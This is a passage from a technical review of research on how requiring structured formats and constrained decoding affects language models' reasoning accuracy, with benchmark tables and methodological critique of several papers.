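The table shows the average change from free-form accuracy across the three reasoning benchmarks. Constrained decoding covered all four formats for the open-weight and OpenAI models, but only JSON for Claude and Grok.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change with the format requested in the prompt | Change with constrained decoding added |
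|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| qwen3-8b | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| olmo3.1-32b | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| olmo3-7b | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| smollm3-3b | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| nemotron3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| gpt-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| grok-4.1-fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

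All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues divided the models' results into 144 cells, one for each combination of model, benchmark, format and decoding method. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 cells and rose significantly in 4, by McNemar's test. If formats had no effect, about 7 cells would show significant changes by chance, split between losses and gains.

The losses were most consistent on MATH-500, where they were significant in 40 of 48 cells. On GPQA, only 7 of 48 cells showed a significant effect in either direction. That is partly because GPQA is smaller, since qwen3-32b lost about 7 points on both benchmarks when the prompt asked for JSON. No format was consistently the worst.

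Asking for LaTeX also lowered the five compared models' scores on the writing test, by 5 to 16 points. The language model that graded the writing might simply have penalized the LaTeX commands, but most of the loss remained when the researchers removed the commands and had it grade the remaining prose.

Among the closed models, gpt-5-nano lost about as much accuracy as the open-weight models. The three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt alone requested the format. On average, gpt-5.4-nano gained 2.5 points, but only because it gained about 10 points on ZebraLogic. It lost an average of about 1.5 points on the other two benchmarks.

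gpt-5.4-nano did very badly when constrained decoding enforced a format other than JSON. On MATH-500 it lost 59 points in XML and 29 in LaTeX, but gained 2 in JSON. Its replies became much shorter, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same prompt and XML grammar, it scored 29.5% and the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON. A developer who needs XML from such a model would be safer requesting it in the prompt and checking the result.

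Four closed models from three companies are too few to show that closed models in general avoid the loss of accuracy. The tests also left out the largest open-weight models and used only simple schemas.

### The prompt and the decoder

Much of the earlier research on format costs blamed constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the format cost into two parts:

format cost = (A_free − A_prompt) + (A_prompt − A_mask)

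A_free is free-form accuracy, A_prompt is accuracy when the prompt requests a format, and A_mask is accuracy when constrained decoding also enforces it. A_free − A_prompt is the accuracy lost to the request, and A_prompt − A_mask is the additional loss from constrained decoding. For the open-weight models, average accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% with a request and 55.7% with constrained decoding, so the request lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6.

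For a stricter comparison, the researchers used only the prompt that contained both a grammar and examples, and ran it with and without constrained decoding. Of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a significant effect. The prompt alone produced an effect in 36 of these. Constrained decoding contributed in 15, including 3 where it was the only cause. The researchers put the average loss from the prompt at 3.9 points and the additional loss from the decoder at 1.6.

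Other measurements support this conclusion. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy did not rise with it. Of the questions that models had answered correctly in free form, they got nearly the same share wrong when the prompt only requested a format (24.1%) as when constrained decoding was added (25.9%). The format did not cause all of these errors, since the researchers drew one random reply per question and some answers would also change in a repeated free-form test.

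Errors were also most common where the format changed the length of the reply most. Structured replies were usually shorter than free-form ones, by a median of 162 tokens over all the pairs. The relationship between length and errors looked almost the same with and without constrained decoding, which again suggests that the request for a format is the main cause.

Individual cells differ widely, which the averages don't show. Each figure below is the change from free-form accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over the three prompts.

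| Model and format | Format requested in the prompt | Constrained decoding added |
|---|---|---|
| smollm3-3b, JSON | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| qwen3-32b, JSON | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| olmo3.1-32b, XML | −4.1 | −12.0 |
| nemotron3-nano, LaTeX | −24.7 | −4.2 |

For smollm3-3b, constrained decoding nearly doubled the accuracy loss in JSON. It increased the loss even more with the prompt that contained examples but no grammar, from 4.0 to 24.2 points. With the prompt used for the 3.9 and 1.6 figures, the loss grew only from 16.6 to 21.9. The prompt therefore strongly affects how much of the loss appears to come from the decoder.

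Constrained decoding sometimes reduced the accuracy loss instead. With examples but no grammar in the prompt, nemotron3-nano lost 44.9 points on MATH-500 when answering in XML, but only 1.9 when constrained decoding enforced the format. The average of 1.6 points is what remains after large losses in some conditions partly cancel large gains in others.

Most agent software uses JSON. In the table of results, average accuracy on MATH-500 across the six open-weight models falls by 6.6 points when the prompt requests JSON and by 11.0 points when constrained decoding is added. Constrained decoding accounts for about two fifths of the 11.0-point loss. On GPQA, it adds almost nothing to the loss from requesting JSON. The request is the larger cause on average, but an operator who uses a small open-weight model for mathematical work should test constrained decoding separately.

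The results suggest a limit to what better decoding can achieve. Grammar-aligned decoding can at best correct the distortion that masking introduces, and it does not recover the accuracy models lose when they are asked for the format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason before they had to produce the format.

### Cases where a format helped

Lee and colleagues examined the cases where structured output improved accuracy and found several causes. The weakest model, smollm3-3b, scored 22.9% on GPQA in free form, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Restricting its output to valid answers could raise that score without improving its reasoning.

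In other cases the free-form replies were unusually poor. On ZebraLogic, 16% of the free-form replies from olmo3.1-32b were guesses with no reasoning. A structured format prevented this by requiring a non-empty reasoning field. With the guesses excluded, three of the model's four gains disappeared or turned into losses.

The format could also lead a model to a better method. In free form, nemotron3-nano often began a ZebraLogic puzzle by filling in a table before it had considered all the clues, and early mistakes then led to others. JSON made it reason step by step in a dedicated field. With one of the XML prompts, the gain came from longer replies, which had a median of more than 2,000 tokens, compared with 160 in free form.

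The gains of gpt-5.4-nano and grok-4.1-fast on ZebraLogic seem to reflect better reasoning too. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen cases per model in which only the structured reply was correct. Most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors, in which the model picked the wrong person or object in the puzzle and not just the wrong letter. The researchers think the structure helped the models apply the clues more reliably.

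This explanation does not account for all of their results. They state that neither model gained on MATH-500 or GPQA, but in their table, grok-4.1-fast gained 1.4 to 5.6 points on MATH-500, depending on the format, even without constrained decoding. Claude-haiku-4.5 also made small gains on most combinations of benchmark and format.

The gains show that the accuracy lost by requiring a format depends partly on the quality of the free-form prompt. If that prompt lets a model guess while the schema requires reasoning, structured output can look better for reasons that have little to do with JSON. A developer could test this by asking for the same reasoning in free form.

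### What is missing for the newest models

None of these accuracy tests covers a model released since mid-2026. The results for gpt-5.4-nano, claude-haiku-4.5 and grok-4.1-fast are encouraging, but gpt-5.4-nano's accuracy collapsed in XML, which shows that a newer model can do worse than its predecessor in a particular format. Operators cannot assume that a required format no longer reduces accuracy for the model they use.

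A more recent paper, *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), measures how unusual answers are rather than how accurate they are. It compares replies in prose with replies in a machine-readable format, using requests with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". Its measure is surprisal, −log₂ s, where s is the answer's probability. An answer with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and rarer answers have more.

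The average fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 bits in the required format, so the models moved towards more common answers. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the most common answer. Any tree is a correct answer to the request, so an accuracy test would have missed this effect.

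## Why the cost varies with the model, the schema and the task

Requiring JSON lowers accuracy by more than ten points in some models and has no effect in others. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan attributes the difference to spare capacity, the ability a model has left after meeting the task's demands. To write valid JSON, a model must track brackets, field order, data types and escape characters while it reasons. According to the hypothesis, a model can do both if it finds the task easy, but its reasoning gets worse if the task already takes it near its limits.

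### The same content in prose and in JSON

Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, all four scored between 87% and 97% in every format, and no difference was significant. The main test, MATH-Hard, used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection.

The free-form prompt told the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt was about twenty times as long. It required the model to restate the problem, classify it, rate its difficulty, list the known and unknown values with their units, and describe a strategy and its pitfalls. The model then had to write out each step with a description, inputs, a result and a check, and suggest another way to verify the solution before giving the final answer.

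A model could do worse with this prompt because of the JSON or because of all the extra content. Fan therefore added a prose prompt that asked for the same content under plain headings, which splits the loss into two parts:

A_free − A_JSON = (A_free − A_prose) + (A_prose − A_JSON)

The first part of the cost comes from the extra content, and the second comes from writing it as JSON. Most of the figures below are averages of three runs.

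| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON | Heavy XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 8 points from the extra content and another 28 from the JSON. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points from the extra content and 19 from the JSON. XML had a similar effect, so the losses aren't specific to JSON syntax.

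### Replies that ran out of room

Truncation explains most of Haiku's loss more simply than competition between reasoning and formatting does. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached that limit in 49% of its replies under the heavy schema, compared with 5% for Sonnet and none for GPT-4o-mini. The final answer is the last field, so a truncated reply usually lacks it, and 45 of Haiku's 49 truncated replies were wrong. When the scoring program could not read the answer field, it took the last number in the text, so the paper can report no parsing failures even though about half of Haiku's heavy-schema replies were incomplete.

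Raising the limit recovered most of the loss:

| Prompt and token limit | Haiku's accuracy | Truncated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form, 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| Heavy JSON, 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| Heavy JSON, 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| Heavy JSON, 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

Most of the 28 points attributed to JSON in the first table come from a low token limit. Fan treats the remaining gap of 4.7 points as evidence that the format still competes with reasoning, but 84.0% is higher than the 80.7% Haiku scored with the detailed prose prompt. Fan does not report how many of the prose replies reached the limit, so we can't fairly compare prose and JSON when both have enough tokens.

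Haiku is also wordier than Sonnet. On 77 problems that both Claude models solved in free form, Haiku's median reply had 665 tokens and Sonnet's had 94. Fan uses reply length as a second measure of spare capacity. That makes sense if capacity means room under a token limit, but an operator can raise that limit by changing a setting.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in eight languages and required models to describe a layout as a JSON graph. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, ten of the eleven models produced usable JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's share of usable output fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The paper attributes this to reasoning text that uses up the tokens needed for the JSON. A token limit that is too low can therefore damage the reasoning, the format or both.

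Truncation does not explain the results for GPT-4o-mini. Its median reply was slightly longer under the heavy schema (852 tokens) than in free form (752), yet its score fell by 28 points. Quadrupling the token limit only raised its score from 34% to 36%. This is the paper's best evidence that a heavy schema can lower scores for reasons other than truncation.

Fan also classified the 81 cases in which a model solved a problem in free form but not in heavy JSON. GPT-4o-mini's 25 failures were a mix of missing reasoning steps, wrong methods and arithmetic errors. GPT-4o mostly used a sound method but made arithmetic mistakes. Missing steps accounted for 20 of Haiku's 35 failures, which Fan interprets as Haiku stopping its reasoning to fill in fields. But Haiku often reached the token limit, so many of those steps may be missing because the reply was cut off.

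### Light and heavy schemas

Fan then varied the schema. The minimal version had only an answer field, and the light version added a single reasoning field. The medium version had fields for an approach, a list of short steps and an answer. The heavy version was the long schema from the main test.

| Model | Free-form | Minimal | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
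| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model lost more than a point under the light schema, which has one reasoning field and one answer field. This explains why Lee and colleagues, who used the same two fields and allowed 8,192 tokens, found no loss for Haiku 4.5 in JSON. The two papers' results for Haiku match when the schema and token limit are similar.

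The minimal schema had a different effect. It left GPT-4o no room to reason, and the model's accuracy fell to 17%. The other three models did surprisingly well. Haiku solved nearly 90% of the problems, which would be remarkable without any visible reasoning. However, no decoder enforced the schema, and the scoring program could find an answer outside the JSON object, so these models may have reasoned in ordinary text first.

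That possibility also complicates the comparison between light and heavy schemas. The heavy prompt told the model not to write any text outside the JSON object, but the light and medium prompts did not. Fan acknowledges that prompt length, number of fields and depth of nesting all changed together. The ban on outside text could also account for some of the loss.

*SO-Bench* (2025) tested a different task, filling in schemas with information from images, and its results support the idea that larger schemas are harder for small models. Accuracy fell for every model as the schemas became more deeply nested. With schemas over six levels deep, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced valid output more than 95% of the time, while a 4-billion-parameter model's rate dropped by around 40%. These results show that the format becomes harder to follow, but the task was extraction, so they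 don't show that reasoning suffers.

### Delayed formatting and the choice of interface

If writing JSON interferes with reasoning, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before it starts the JSON. Fan tested this by asking for a solution in ordinary language, followed by a JSON version in the same reply.

| Model | Free-form | Reasoning, then JSON | Heavy JSON throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
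| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 82.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 56.7% | 37.4% |

Fan calculated that the delay recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o did better with the delay than in free form, perhaps because the two-part instructions themselves helped.

The delayed prompt also required much less JSON than the heavy schema, in a structure close to the medium schema. Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and no delay, so its recovery may be due more to the smaller schema than to the delay. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 10 points higher with the delayed prompt than with the medium schema, so the delay seems to have helped the weaker model, although Fan ran the two experiments separately.

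Fan also compared several interfaces on the same problems. These figures come partly from single runs and differ slightly from the averages above.

| Interface | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| Optional function call, text allowed | 88% | 57% | 57% |
| Reasoning and function call in separate turns | 86% | 51% | 59% |
| Reasoning, then JSON in one reply | 84% | 59% | 55% |
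| JSON mode | not given | 51% | 51% |
| Heavy JSON schema in the prompt | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Forced function call | not given | not given | 10% |

The forced function call performed by far the worst. GPT-4o-mini wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and its median reply shrank to 328 tokens. When the call was optional, the model did not call the function in 92 of 100 cases, so its score of 57% mostly reflects free-form replies. GPT-4o wrote both text and a function call in 70 cases and lost no accuracy.

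GPT-4o-mini scored 9 points lower in JSON mode, which was not a significant difference, and 26 points lower with the heavy schema. An operator who needs JSON from such a model can avoid much of the loss by removing fields that no program uses.

### How far the capacity hypothesis holds

To test the hypothesis beyond mathematics, Fan added two logic tasks and MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, and fitted a logistic regression to the individual answers. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the model is

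log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·J + c·C + d·J·C + benchmark effect

where J is 1 for JSON and 0 for free form. C is the model's capacity, measured by its average free-form accuracy on the other hard benchmarks. A positive d means that JSON does less harm to more capable models. Fan found a positive d (p = 0.004), after allowing for the fact that answers from the same model on the same benchmark are not independent.

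The regression covers only four models, and the two with low capacity are both older OpenAI models, so differences in how the companies trained their models could produce the same pattern. Free-form accuracy also doesn't explain the most striking contrast on MATH-Hard, where Haiku lost 36 points more than Sonnet even though their free-form scores were nearly the same.

Capacity alone would not predict the results on the other tasks. Haiku gained 15 points from JSON on MMLU-Pro's law questions, where the schema made it analyse each option, and lost 13 on physics. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on Shuffled Objects, one of the logic tasks, despite scoring 90% in free form. Such a large loss at 90% makes Fan's suggested threshold, that structured output is safe when free-form accuracy is above 90%, a poor guide.

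The evidence for frontier models is even weaker. Fan tested Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and its score fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON. Ten problems were correct only in free form and three only in JSON, which could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Opus also lost 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, which was not significant either. Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results, and adding a third, much harder benchmark raises p to 0.17. By Fan's own rule, JSON should also have been safe on AIME, because Opus scored well above 90% there in free form.

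Each result on MATH-Hard rests on 100 problems, so a score of 89% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The intervals in the paper are often narrower because they reflect only repeated runs on the same problems and leave out the uncertainty from choosing those problems. Losses of 28 points are far too large for this uncertainty to matter, but it does matter for gaps such as Haiku's last 4.7 points.

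A more serious problem is that Sonnet's score under the heavy schema fell from 93% to 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated that condition, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. The original score is part of the evidence that strong models can follow a format without scoring lower. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's systems and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why only the heavy schema was affected. The later scores would mean that the heavy schema lowers Sonnet's score by about 30 points, even though Sonnet supposedly had capacity to spare. Even if the provider did change something, operators cannot assume that a schema that works today will keep working with the same model name.

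The experiments support the narrower conclusion that long schemas can greatly reduce accuracy on hard problems, partly by exhausting the token limit, while a reasoning field followed by an answer reduces it only slightly. The paper does not establish that spare capacity is the reason, and Fan did not test open-weight models or constrained decoding.

### Structure that represents the problem

The schemas discussed so far mostly format an answer. A field for the problem's estimated difficulty, for example, does not help solve the problem. But a required structure can also represent the problem itself, as an equation or a diagram does, and writing it may then be part of solving the problem.

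Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, studied models that translate a word problem into formulas for another program to solve. For the cafeteria problem that Wei and colleagues used, the model might write `start = 23`, `used = 20` and `bought = 6`, and then `start - used + bought`. The model does not have to do the arithmetic, but a single syntax error can stop the solver.

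Researchers compared thirteen open models with and without a grammar that enforced JSON syntax. Both versions of the prompt asked for JSON, so the experiment separated the effect of constrained decoding from the effect of requesting a format. The table shows some results on 1,000 arithmetic problems, with two worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Translations that ran without the grammar | Accuracy without the grammar | Accuracy with the grammar |
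|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45% | 18% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 30% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 44% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 44% | 39% |
| Mistral 22B | 93% | 42% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 54% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 57% | 38% |

The grammar helped models that made many syntax errors. The four models whose translations ran at least 93% of the time without it all lost accuracy, and none of the other nine did. Raspanti and colleagues suspect that masking distorted the larger models' choices. Their grammar may also have ruled out some correct translations, since it limited expression length and had no negative numbers.

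The results on FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, are weaker than they look. With no examples in the prompt, the grammar raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 5% to 28%, and the share of its translations that ran from 9% to 78%. But only about 36% of the translations that ran gave the right answer, and guessing would do almost as well because each problem has three possible answers. Gemma 2 9B's gain was more convincing. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 51%, and 57% of its translations that ran were correct.

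A solver does much of the reasoning in these experiments. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a structure can help a model that has to do all the reasoning itself. It uses Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which the model is told which variables in a system are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose A, B and C are all correlated, but A and C become independent once B is known. Three causal graphs fit: A → B → C, C → B → A, and A ← B → C. The claim "A causes B" is true only in the first, so it does not follow from the data. In general, the correct answer is yes if and only if the claim holds in every graph that fits. A CPDAG, or completed partially directed acyclic graph, summarizes these graphs in one diagram, with an arrow where they agree on the direction and a plain line where they don't.

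The model first reasoned freely and then recorded a CPDAG under a schema with separate fields for connected pairs, arrows and lines. In a second turn it received its own graph and answered the question. The baseline used one turn, with detailed instructions for the same kind of analysis. Only 180 of the 1,162 claims are true, so a model could reach 84% accuracy by always answering no. The researchers therefore used the F1 score,

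F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of yes answers that are correct and R is the share of true claims that the model finds.

Over three runs, the graph raised the average F1 score of Qwen3.5-27B from 77.5 to 86.5. The score rose in every run, by 4 to 13 points, but the smallest gain was not significant. When the model wrote its first-turn analysis in prose instead, it scored 67.6, while the baseline in the same batch scored 73.0, so a second turn alone was not enough to produce the gain. Without constrained decoding, the score fell from 86.4 to 76.9, largely because the share of usable graphs dropped from 97% to 75%.

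Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model used the graph. They hid the original problem and replaced the correct graph with another valid one that implied the opposite answer. The model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases, compared with 2 of 192 when they only reordered the entries. This kind of record is more informative for an operator than a reasoning field that the model may ignore, because a program can check the graph and the graph's content affects the answer.

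The benefit depends on how well the structure fits the task. In a test of spatial relations with two versions of GPT-5.6, a graph worked better than a prose summary, but both did worse than answering directly, which was over 99% accurate. On questions about family relationships, accuracy fell to about 20% with the graph, compared with 71% and 55% with prose. Even with correct graphs, the models reached only 34%, because they could not reliably work out the relationships from the graphs.

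The interface could also cancel out the benefit of a suitable structure. When Sun and colleagues forced GPT-5.4-mini to call the function that recorded the graph, its median reasoning length on the largest problems fell from about 5,000 tokens to 800. More than half of its graphs contained no arrows, and its F1 score was 74.7, almost 11 points below the baseline. Making the call optional and asking for it in the prompt raised the score to 88.6. On a GPT-5.6 model, forcing the call made no detectable difference.

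## Letting the model reason first and format afterwards

Models lose accuracy mainly when they have to reason and format at the same time, so a developer can recover much of the loss by separating the two tasks. Some methods work through any provider's interface, while others require control over how the software picks each token. In most of them, the model writes the structured record after it finishes reasoning, so the record may contradict the reasoning.

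### Separation through an ordinary interface

The method with the least overhead is to put a reasoning field first in the schema. This takes only one call, but the reasoning still has to obey the format. Lee and colleagues gave all four of their formats a reasoning field, but their XML grammar bans < and > inside the text, so under constrained decoding a model cannot write "x < 5" while solving a mathematics problem.

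With extended thinking, the model writes its reasoning r outside the schema and then the structured output s. If q is the question and f the format instructions, the model draws

r from p(r | q, f), then s from p(s | q, f, r)

The format instructions are in the model's context while it thinks, but they seem to affect the thinking very little. Lee and colleagues found that at most about 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned the format. The length of the thinking also depended mostly on the question, and lengths in the free-form and structured conditions had a correlation of 0.72.

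Using two calls hides the format until the model has answered. The first call produces a free answer a, and the second converts it:

a from p(a | q), then s from p(s | q, f, a)

In the returns example, the first call might produce "The parcel arrived 32 days ago, so it falls outside the return period." The second call receives that sentence along with the task and the schema, and produces `{"answer": "refuse"}`. The developer can use constrained decoding for the second call to guarantee that the output matches the schema. Fan's delayed-formatting prompt, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss, had the model reason and then format in a single reply.

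### How much accuracy two calls and thinking recovered

Lee and colleagues compared each method with a single structured call without thinking, using the six open-weight models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats, for 72 comparisons per method. Two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

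Thinking also improves many free-form answers, so some of the gain from it is unrelated to format. On MATH-500, it raised qwen3-32b's free-form accuracy from 84.4% to 93.7%. The table therefore uses free-form output with thinking as the baseline for structured output with thinking, and free-form output without thinking as the baseline for the other two columns. The figures are changes from the baseline in percentage points, averaged over formats and prompts.

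| Model | MATH-500: one call | MATH-500: two calls | MATH-500: thinking | GPQA: one call | GPQA: two calls | GPQA: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | −7 | +2 | 0 | −6 | +1 | −1 |
| qwen3-8b | −8 | −1 | +1 | −5 | +7 | +2 |
| olmo3.1-32b | −5 | +3 | −2 | −2 | +8 | +2 |
| olmo3-7b | −7 | +1 | 0 | −5 | +4 | +2 |
| smollm3-3b | −10 | 0 | −3 | +3 | +4 | +3 |
| nemotron3-nano | −6 | +1 | 0 | −8 | −7 | +4 |

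Both methods recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to formatting on MATH-500. Eight of the 11 comparisons in which thinking made results worse were on ZebraLogic, and the format probably wasn't the cause. Thinking also lowered olmo3-7b's free-form accuracy there from 69.3% to 51.7%, perhaps because some replies reached the 8,192-token limit.

Thinking did not help with writing. Asking qwen3-32b for LaTeX lowered its writing score by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 points with it, but by only 0.5 points with two calls. This is probably because a model can work out a puzzle's answer before it starts formatting, but usually composes the final prose while writing the LaTeX. Two calls let it finish the prose first, though they did not help every model as much, and qwen3-8b still lost 6.1 points with two calls.

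### What a model can compute without room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for letting the model reason first. Its theorem concerns grammars that permit only a finite number of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". It assumes that the model is a transformer with a fixed number of layers, that its numerical precision grows as the logarithm of the input length, and that each token is picked deterministically.

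Under these assumptions, the only yes-or-no problems the model can solve are those in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in n. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, the class in the theorem by Li and colleagues, who assumed fixed precision.

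A finite set of outputs has a longest member, of k tokens, so the model makes at most k passes. Earlier work had shown that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce one pass. Connecting k such circuits in series still gives constant depth, because k does not depend on n, the length of the question.

One example is deciding whether a route exists from point s to point t in a network of one-way streets. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can answer correctly for every network when it is allowed to write only "yes" or "no".

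Banerjee and colleagues also showed that a grammar can avoid this limit if it has the form

output ::= reasoning answer

where only the answer has to follow the original grammar. For any procedure that a computer can finish in t(n) steps, with t(n) a polynomial, some transformer can carry out the procedure by writing t(n) reasoning tokens first. The reasoning in this proof consists of codes for the computer's successive states, so the result does not show that ordinary prose helps a trained model.

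The theorem does not explain all losses from format constraints. A JSON object with an open-ended text field has infinitely many possible values, and Banerjee and colleagues left that case open. The losses that Lee and colleagues measured occurred with such a field, so they need another explanation. An extended thinking phase also gives the model room for reasoning, which is not included in the theorem.

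### Switching the constraint on during a reply

CRANE, the decoding method that Banerjee and colleagues built on this idea, lets the model write freely until it produces a start marker, `<<`. The software then enforces the grammar until the model produces the end marker, `>>`. After that the model writes freely again, so it can include several constrained expressions in its reasoning. The model has to be prompted to use the markers, and the software needs access to the token probabilities, which some providers do not expose.

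Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which the model writes a formula instead of a number. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% with CRANE and 29% with either ordinary constrained decoding or free reasoning. It also made fewer syntax errors with CRANE than with free reasoning, as the share of valid formulas rose from 82% to 94%. Across nine models, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning. On FOLIO's 203 logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% with CRANE and 39% with constrained decoding.

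*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler switch called In-Writing. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, then the software enforces the schema until the record is complete. The first version had two triggers, an opening curly bracket and the end-of-sequence token, which normally stops generation. A model can produce a bracket while it is still reasoning, and the software then cuts the reasoning short. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K with this version. With the end-of-sequence token as the only trigger, it scored 93.4%, because the software waited until the model would otherwise have stopped.

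The table compares this final version with constrained decoding from the first token and with two-stage formatting, in which a second model extracts the answer. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Task and model | JSON throughout | Second model extracts the answer | Trigger at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, SmolLM3-3B | 46.7% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 89.2% | 89.8% | 91.8% |
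| Last Letter, Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Last Letter, Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 86.8% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3.5-2B | 61.7% | 52.3% | 50.5% |
| Diagnosis, Gemma 2 9B | 53.0% | 22.9% | 50.1% |

The trigger method usually did best, but using JSON throughout still scored higher in three of these six cases. The paper also reports much larger gains over free-form output, but these are little evidence of better reasoning, because the reasoning text was identical in both conditions. The program that scored free-form replies searched for a fixed phrase such as "answer is:", and it could extract an answer from only 47% of Qwen3-1.7B's free-form replies to GSM8K.

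Nguyen and colleagues also report gains of up to 32 points over CRANE on GSM-Symbolic. They argue that CRANE's grammar prevents models from using functions they need, such as rounding. However, they marked their own results by hand and accepted different division and rounding operators as equivalent, whereas a program checked CRANE's formulas for equivalence. Some of the gain may therefore come from more lenient marking.

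### Constrained decoding after a free draft

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model writes an unconstrained draft, and a second pass then uses constrained decoding, with the question and the draft as input. This is nearly the same as making two calls and constraining only the second, but they offer a different explanation of why it works.

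Their explanation starts from α, the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. Masking changes the model's distribution most when α is small. The expected total change, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), is

D = E[ Σₜ log(1/αₜ) ]

If a model is likely to start with "The answer is" and gives an opening bracket a probability of only 0.01, the bracket adds log(100), or 4.6 nats, of surprisal. Once the context contains a finished draft, JSON is the likely continuation. If the bracket then has a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1 nats.

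A large D does not prove that the answer gets worse, because forcing an unlikely bracket could leave the answer unaffected. Reddy and colleagues show that the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most √(D/2). When D is 4.6, this bound is about 1.5, which rules nothing out because the score cannot change by more than 1.

In one of their examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a schema with only an answer field. Under ordinary constrained decoding it wrote 27, the value of 2x − 1, and with a draft it wrote 14, the correct answer. The larger tests used a schema with a list of steps before the answer:

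| Model | GSM8K: constrained | GSM8K: draft first | MATH-500: constrained | MATH-500: draft first | MATH-500: free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
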